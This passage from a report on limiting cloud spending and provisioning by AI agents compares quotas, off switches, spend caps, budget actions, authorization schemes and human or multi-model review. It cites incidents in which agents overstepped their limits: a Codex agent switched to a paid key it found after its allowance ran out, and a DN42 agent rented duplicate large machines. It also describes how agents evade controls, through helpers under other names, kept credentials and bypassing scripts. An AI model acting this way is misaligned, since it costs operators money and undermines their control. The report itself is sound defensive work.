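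The cap slows repairs when many machines really have failed. If 330 of 1,000 servers break and the software may replace only 50 every half-hour, the last batch waits three hours. Adding the replacements first and removing the old servers later avoids most of this delay, though the customer pays for both in the meantime.

An agent could need a person's approval for any deletion above the cap. But a cap on the number of deletions doesn't prevent a single disastrous one, as in the Kiro outage.

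Spare machines that are already running can cover for a failure without any software having to decide to add more. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* calls a system statically stable if it keeps working when something it depends on fails. Suppose a service needs six machines at its busiest and runs in three zones. With two machines in each zone, losing a zone leaves four, and the service must request two more from the control plane. With three in each zone, six remain and no request is needed, but the customer pays for nine machines instead of six, or 50% more.

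The control plane may well be unavailable at that moment. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* reports that the bank had seen AWS's Fargate container service fail to start new tasks while EC2's control plane was down. Buildkite's *Post-incident review for 20th October 2025* (2025) describes how the company got through part of AWS's October outage. Buildkite paused its own releases to avoid losing machines it couldn't replace. When it ran out of capacity, it moved some customers to a group of machines it had scaled up earlier for a load test. This helped only temporarily, because the outage continued through Buildkite's busiest hours. The worst-affected customers waited over an hour for jobs to start.

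The spare machines were there by luck, but they worked in a real outage. A provisioning agent could not have done better, because AWS was refusing new machines to everyone. An operator who relies on an agent to add capacity in an emergency still needs a reserve for the most important services.

### Off switches

An off switch stops the automation from making further changes and leaves the existing machines running. AWS ended the load-balancer errors in October 2025 by turning off automatic failover. Another team stopped its autoscaler from relaunching machines by fixing the group at its current size. Google recommends making the switch fast, easy to find and well documented, and ensuring that on-call engineers know how to scale by hand afterwards.

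A switch that turns off an autoscaler has to keep it off. Reddit's engineers had stopped their autoscaler, but a configuration tool restarted it. The switch also has to work when other systems fail, because during the AWS outage customers could not always sign in to the website.

Agents make this harder because their work may continue after the model is stopped. In the case of the developer whose Codex session ran out of allowance, separate scripts made the paid calls. A complete switch would have to end those scripts, block new calls to create machines and list the machines still running. It should probably not delete all of those machines automatically, since some may hold the only copy of a result.

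While the automation is off, it can't make repairs or add capacity. Someone also has to notice the problem before switching it off. Buildkite's September runaway was over in about six and a half minutes, and the DN42 operator took a day to notice. Google suggests that engineers consider automatic triggers for when these systems go badly out of control, and a limit on new machines per hour could serve as one.

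### One limit for all of an agent's copies

Most of these controls are weaker if they apply to each copy of a program separately. If each copy of an agent is allowed to run ten machines, twenty copies can run 200. An agent that starts helpers gets around such a limit without intending to.

Google had the same problem with large customers whose requests reach many servers at once. It gives each customer one worldwide allowance, measured in processor time. Its software adds up the customer's use across all servers in real time and tells each server how much more it may accept. For agents, every copy and script would have to draw on one shared allowance for the whole task.

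The service that keeps the shared count must check it and reserve a machine in a single step. Otherwise, two copies could both read "nine of ten machines in use" and each create one, bringing the total to eleven. The agents also depend on this service, and if it fails, they should create nothing. An operator can avoid that dependency by dividing the allowance in advance, for example by giving five copies two machines each. This is simpler and works even when the copies can't communicate, but a copy that needs three machines has to stop at two even if the other four copies need none.

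## Controls on permissions, quotas and spending

A shared allowance works only if an agent cannot obtain machines without drawing on it, so operators also need controls that the cloud provider enforces outside the agent's software. These controls act at different times, and the later one acts, the more an agent can spend beforehand. Some limit in advance what the agent can request, some refuse a request when it arrives, some respond within minutes of a machine starting, and some act only once billing data is available.

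### What a delay costs

Suppose a mistake makes an agent create 300 machines at once. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, it spends $600 an hour, or $10 a minute. The operator's maximum loss depends on the control:

| Control | Maximum loss |
|---|---|
| A quota of 10 machines | $20 an hour, or $480 a day |
| An alert when machines start, with the machines stopped after 10 minutes | $100 |
| Billing data 24 hours late, with the machines stopped as soon as it arrives | $14,400 |
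| The quota and the alert together | About $3.33 |

A quota limits how many resources an account can have, and therefore how fast it can spend. The total can still grow over time, so if nobody notices the ten machines for 30 days, they also cost $14,400. An alert can shorten the period of spending, but an agent that started 3,000 machines would still spend $1,000 in the same ten minutes. The alert also depends on a quick response. If a person takes another hour to stop the 300 machines, the loss rises from $100 to $700.

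Under a spending cap, the delay adds to the cap:

maximum loss = cap + spending per hour × delay in hours

If an agent spends $10 a minute, a $200 cap that takes effect ten minutes after the agent reaches it allows a loss of $300. If the cap relies on data that is 24 hours late, the loss could reach $14,600.

### Before the request: accounts and credentials

InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own AWS account within the company's group of accounts. The company can then attach a service control policy (SCP), which limits what anyone in that account can do, including its administrators. An agent with full control of the account therefore cannot remove the policy. In a shared account, a ban on large machines would also block colleagues who need them.

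A separate account for the agent has its own quotas and bill, and the operator can easily list everything the agent created there. This separation helps less if the agent has to repair a live service, because it then needs access to the account where that service runs.

Credentials should allow only what the task requires. In the $14,000 Bedrock theft, narrower permissions would have blocked calls to the more expensive models, although the thieves could still have used the cheap one that the agency needed. The agency's keys were also permanent, whereas a stolen credential that expires after an hour soon stops working.

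A machine keeps running after the credential used to launch it expires, and it can have credentials of its own. AWS lets a customer attach a role, which is a set of permissions, to a virtual machine. Programs on the machine then receive fresh temporary credentials for as long as it runs. An agent with a one-hour credential could therefore create a machine that still has access after the hour ends. AWS requires separate permissions to launch a machine and to attach a role to it, so an operator can withhold the second permission or limit it to a single role that allows very little.

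AWS's new system for giving each agent its own identity should make such restrictions easier to manage, but it was still a preview in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. The system would not cover credentials for other companies' services. The Codex agent that used up its subscription continued by using a key it found in its working folder, so an operator also has to remove keys and payment methods that the agent doesn't need.

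### At the request: refusals and quotas

A hard ceiling blocks an excessive request when it arrives, before the customer owes anything for it. For example, an AWS service control policy (SCP) can block requests to create large machines. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant cited by InfoQ, argues that restricting an agent to small machines limits the damage it can do.

Limiting the size of machines an agent can provision caps its spending only if the operator also limits their number. The DN42 agent's machines had 48 virtual processors each. Smaller machines in the same family cost proportionally less, so 120 machines with two processors each would cost as much as one of the agent's sets of five.

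Quotas can provide the missing limit. AWS counts the virtual processors of most ordinary machines against a quota. With a quota of 16, AWS would have refused even the first 48-processor machine. Sixteen processors of that type cost about $0.72 an hour, or $17 a day.

But AWS applies this processor quota separately in each region, so an agent with access to ten regions could run 160 processors unless an SCP blocks the regions it doesn't need. A processor quota also doesn't limit outgoing traffic, database reads or calls to AI models, which accounted for most of the cost in several of the incidents.

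AWS can now monitor some quotas and automatically request an increase when a customer nears one, according to the consultancy FivexL's *AWS News You Can Actually Use In 2026*. This is useful for a growing website but undermines a quota meant to contain an agent. The operator should leave the feature off in the agent's account and deny the agent permission to request increases.

If agents reach their tools through a gateway, the operator can set rules on each tool call. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, a gateway with a policy attached blocks every call the policy does not allow. AWS designed the policy language, Cedar, so that software can analyse the rules. Checking a few rules should be easier than predicting an agent's behaviour.

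In December 2026, AWS previewed a service called Greenlight. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that a company writes rules for its agents and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents cannot break them, so the company doesn't have to test each situation separately. But the proof covers only the rules the company wrote. A rule limiting an agent to ten machines, for example, would not stop it from running up thousands of dollars in traffic charges from one of them.

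### Money limits at the request

A provider can enforce a spending limit in advance if it knows what a request will cost. For example, Amazon Braket, which rents out time on quantum computers, rejects a task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025). The limit does not cover simulators or other parts of Braket.

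This is harder for a virtual machine, because its cost depends on how long it runs. An operator's own software could work around this by giving each machine a fixed lifetime. For a $2-an-hour machine with an eight-hour lifetime, the software would deduct $16 from the agent's budget at the start and delete the machine after eight hours. The agent could not start another machine unless the remaining budget covered that machine's whole lifetime. Traffic charges would still need a separate limit.

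In December 2026, AWS also introduced dollar limits for AI models in Amazon Bedrock Gateway, where administrators choose which models each user or group may use and how much they may spend. The gateway enforces these budgets before a request reaches the model, according to an AWS press release on PR Newswire, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能，让企业更有信心在生产环境中规模化部署AI*. But Kelly (2026), in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*, writes that administrators can block spending once a limit is reached, so it isn't clear whether the block is always automatic.

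These limits could have contained the Bedrock bills if the calls had gone through the gateway. They do not apply to rented machines. AWS has also added budget and time limits to its agent payment service, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026).

### Minutes later: alerts on creation

If a request succeeds, the provider's activity log gives the quickest warning of trouble. AWS CloudTrail records a new machine within minutes, well before the cost appears in billing data. InfoQ advises setting up alerts on three kinds of call before giving an agent any credentials: starting virtual machines, creating resources from a CloudFormation template, and calling an AI model. In the DN42 case, these alerts would have gone off for both the second and third copies of the template, long before the operator's card was charged.

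The operator could set a threshold, such as more than ten new machines in an hour, and have software remove the agent's permission to create more when it is crossed. The software would also have to stop the surplus machines, because removing the permission leaves them running. If an agent normally creates dozens of machines a day, a threshold would be more practical than an alert for each one, which would soon become a nuisance.

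Minutes are still too slow for a deletion like the one in Cursor, which only a refusal at the request could have prevented.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud introduced spend caps, which stop further use of a service, in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services:

- the Gemini API
- Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI
- Cloud Run
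- Cloud Run functions, for small programs that run on demand

Google's cap does not cover its virtual machines, so it would not have stopped an agent that rented machines as the DN42 agent did. Google says it will extend the cap to more services.

Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Google emails the project's owners when spending reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap, then blocks new use of the service. Requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for them. The customer also keeps paying fixed costs, such as storage and machines that stay on, and Google deletes nothing.

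Google estimates the cost of some services from their list prices so that spending caps can take effect before the final figures arrive. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, promises that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. For services without a fast estimate, caps are subject to the usual billing delay, which can exceed a day. The customer pays for anything spent before the cap takes effect, so Google suggests setting it a little below the real limit.

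A cap could have helped the customer whose misused Gemini key cost over €54,000 in 13 hours, an average of about €69 a minute. At that steady rate, an €80 cap that stopped charges ten minutes after they reached the limit would have kept the loss to around €770.

It would have been less reliable for Milkie Way, whose $72,000 bill was mostly for database reads. The database is not an eligible service, but a cap on Cloud Run could have stopped the program reading it. At their peak, the reads cost $600 a minute, so a five-minute delay in enforcing the cap would have cost $3,000, and a day's delay would have made the cap useless.

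The rules for lifting a cap are another weakness. Nambi wrote at launch that the block would stay until someone removed it, but according to Google's current documentation, it ends automatically at the start of the next month. If nobody has fixed the fault, an agent that the cap stopped on 30 September can start spending again on 1 October.

A person can also lift the cap early, but it then won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount. Moving a project to another billing account removes its caps. The agent should therefore have no billing permissions, or it could remove its own limit.

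### AWS's spend limits and budget actions

AWS is releasing a spend limit to a small number of customers. It applies to a whole project, including its virtual machines, so it covers much more than Google's caps. If the project reaches the limit, AWS stops all the project's resources and keeps the data, but permanently deletes it after 90 days without action from the customer.

The lowest limit a customer can choose is $20 or a cautious estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is higher. If an agent has already started many machines, the customer has to stop them before setting a low limit.

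Customers can also choose controls that act earlier, based on when AWS expects the project to reach its limit:

- About seven days before, AWS blocks the launch of new resources.
- About five days before, it pauses idle machines and databases.
- About four days before, it pauses the active resources that cost the most.

These stages suit spending that rises gradually. An agent that spends $600 an hour would reach a $1,000 limit in 100 minutes, so all three stages would be due at once. AWS gives no figure for how quickly it detects that a project has reached its limit. It describes the limit as the most a customer will pay each month and, in effect, refers to usage that it "did not" bill when a project is paused, which suggests AWS may absorb some of the excess. Google explicitly makes the customer pay the excess.

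"Pausing" can also destroy data. If a virtual machine is one of the project's largest costs, AWS copies its attached disks and then terminates it, which loses anything held only in memory. For a custom AI model with reserved capacity on Bedrock, AWS deletes the model's weights, and the customer has to train it again. AWS recommends spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for live services only if a short interruption is acceptable.

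Customers without access to the new limit can use the older budget actions. AWS's *Configuring budget actions* describes three responses to a budget threshold: denying permissions to a user or role, applying an SCP, or acting on particular virtual machines or databases. Actual or forecast costs can trigger an action, and the customer chooses whether it runs automatically or waits for approval.

None of these is ideal for a runaway agent. Denying permissions prevents new machines but leaves the existing ones running. Stopping machines works only on those the customer has individually selected in advance, which won't include an agent's unexpected ones. Budget actions also rely on the delayed billing data. One practitioner cited by InfoQ estimated that a thief could spend the whole $14,000 of the Bedrock case before an SCP took effect.

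Budget Controls for AWS, a ready-made package, has the same weakness because it uses the same budgets. By default, AWS sends an email at 80% of the budget and starts automatic action at 90%. An agent spending $600 an hour against a $1,000 budget would go from the first threshold to the second in ten minutes, and it could cross both a day before the data shows it.

Anomaly detection flags unusual spending rather than spending above a fixed amount. Google's new version learns each project's normal daily costs, checks early cost signals and lists the three items that contribute most to an increase. It sends a warning but doesn't stop anything. Anomaly detection is most useful for waste that continues for weeks, such as the misconfigured job that ran at Amazon for five months.

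### Whether these controls have stopped an agent

The evidence that most of these controls would work comes from how providers enforce them. InfoQ argues that controls that have existed for years would have blocked the requests in both the DN42 and the $14,000 Bedrock incidents. This is probably right about the DN42 agent's first request, because an account that refuses 48-processor machines would have refused it.

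It is less certain what the agent would have done next. It might have settled for one small machine or rented a large number of them.

None of the published accounts of the DN42, Codex and Bedrock bills describes a quota, an event alert or a spending cap that stopped the spending. In one Codex case, the subscription limit only led the agent to switch to a paid service. The closest example of a successful control is the fixed maximum that stopped Buildkite's autoscaler in September.

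This lack of examples is only weak evidence against the controls, because an operator whose quota worked has little to report.

### Why a money limit is not enough

A cheap machine can be dangerous if it comes with powerful credentials. Zhu and Wang's *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The order, price and delivery are all correct, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks, which a spending limit would not detect.

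They also describe an agent that is allowed one helper but enrols four free ones under different names. In another example, an agent gets a refund for a service but keeps the credential that came with it. The refund goes back into the budget, so the agent could buy a second credential while the first still works.

Zhu and Wang therefore separate obtaining a resource from being allowed to use it. Their scheme has six steps:

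1. **Propose.** The agent requests a resource, and software outside the agent checks whether the task allows it.
2. **Reserve.** The software sets aside the money or other allowance.
3. **Dispatch.** It sends the order to the provider.
4. **Quarantine.** When the resource arrives, the software keeps it out of the agent's reach. It might create a machine without starting it, or hold a credential in a vault.
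5. **Resolve.** The software reads the provider's own records to find out what the resource can actually do, including which role and network access it has.
6. **Activate.** The software checks those abilities against the task's rules and everything else the agent already holds, and then decides whether to allow the resource.

If important information is missing, the resource stays in quarantine. After the resource is activated, the agent receives only a reference to it, not the credential. The software checks again at each use in case the rules or the resource have changed.

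Two permissions that are harmless separately can be risky in combination, so it is important to consider all the agent's resources together. A rule might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the internet, but not both. The scheme also counts resources by who ultimately controls them, so an agent cannot get a new allowance by using another name or starting a second task under the same controller.

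Zhu and Wang tested the scheme on five kinds of resource: paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and helper agents. For each, they prepared four acceptable sequences of events and eight unsafe ones. The software accepted all 20 acceptable sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected ten of the 40 only when the agent tried to use the resource, which supports the decision to keep checking after activation. A separately written program produced the same result in every case.

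The researchers also compared this with six simpler checks, such as one that looked only at the price. All six accepted all 60 sequences, because the researchers had designed every sequence to pass them. The comparison shows that a price check can miss a dangerous credential, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

In a further test with containers on a local computer, both acceptable cases ran and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized start. No AI model chose the actions in these tests, and the researchers rented no cloud machines and made no payments. The software followed its rules on every prepared case, but the tests did not check whether it can contain a live agent.

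In practice, it is difficult to get the necessary information and to make sure the agent cannot bypass the software. The researchers searched 32 published documents and data formats for agents, payments and related systems for 39 items needed to decide on activation. The sources lacked 1,230 of the 1,248 possible entries, so most of the information would have to come from the provider or from new software.

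The scheme's guarantees also hold only if every acquisition passes through it. They do not cover agents that can run arbitrary commands or connect directly to the internet, as coding agents often can. The Codex agent's own scripts would have bypassed the scheme.

### Approval by a person

An operator can require a person to approve each new machine. Charges for the machine start only after approval, so a slow answer delays the work but doesn't increase the bill. A slow answer does increase the bill when approval is needed to stop machines. If an AWS budget action waits an hour for approval while an agent spends $600 an hour, the customer pays $600 for the delay.

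The main objection to human review is delay. Wheatley reports that many users think it defeats the purpose of automation because agents are constantly waiting. Reviewers may also start to approve requests without enough care when they see dozens of harmless ones an hour, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) argues. He and Yu did not test this with people, and their waiting times for human approval, with a median of 12 minutes, are also assumptions.

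A reviewer who receives 50 requests an hour has 72 seconds for each. If one request in 500 is dangerous, the reviewer sees one every ten hours and may have stopped looking carefully by then.

An operator can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent create a few small machines freely and requiring approval only above that level. Each request should state the total number of machines after the change, their hourly cost, their permissions and when the agent will delete them. A reviewer who sees only a long infrastructure template could easily miss that it creates 300 machines instead of three.

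The provider or deployment software has to block a change until it is approved. A rule requiring approval is not enough if engineers can skip it, as they reportedly did before the Kiro outage.

### Review by several models

AI models can review requests faster than people. In a system designed by He and Yu, several models review each proposed change and vote on it. The models come from different developers and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Each change gets two to seven reviewers, with more for riskier changes, and some roles can veto a change. A separate program makes the change only after checking the votes, so the agent cannot make it alone.

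An agent may have permission to make a change that would be harmful in the circumstances. For example, it might try to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. A fixed rule can block that change, but it may not detect that a folder of old backups contains the only usable copy of the data.

The researchers wrote 500 scenarios from templates and used 400 of them for the final test. Leaving out ambiguous scenarios, they ran each one five times:

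| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviewing its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The mixed panel approved only about two unsafe changes in 600 trials. Its median review time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

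Several copies of one model did no better than a single agent, probably because they often made the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of unsafe changes independently, all three will miss only 0.1%, but if they always make the same mistakes, they will together miss 10%, the same as one reviewer. The identical reviewers used a small, fast model, though, so its weakness may explain part of their poor result.

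He and Yu also simulated the mixed panel with increasingly similar errors. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with independent errors to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 8.4% when the errors fully coincided. Using models from different companies therefore helps only if they fail on different cases, and a misleading log could still make them all fail at once.

The scenarios were synthetic, and the researchers decided which changes were safe. The unsafe examples they describe involve deleting backups, exposing databases or granting excessive permissions, rather than renting too many machines. Reviewers who saw only one request at a time might have approved each of the DN42 agent's duplicate sets, since every copy looked like the first. They would need to know how many machines were already running, and a quota can limit that number without relying on a model's judgment.
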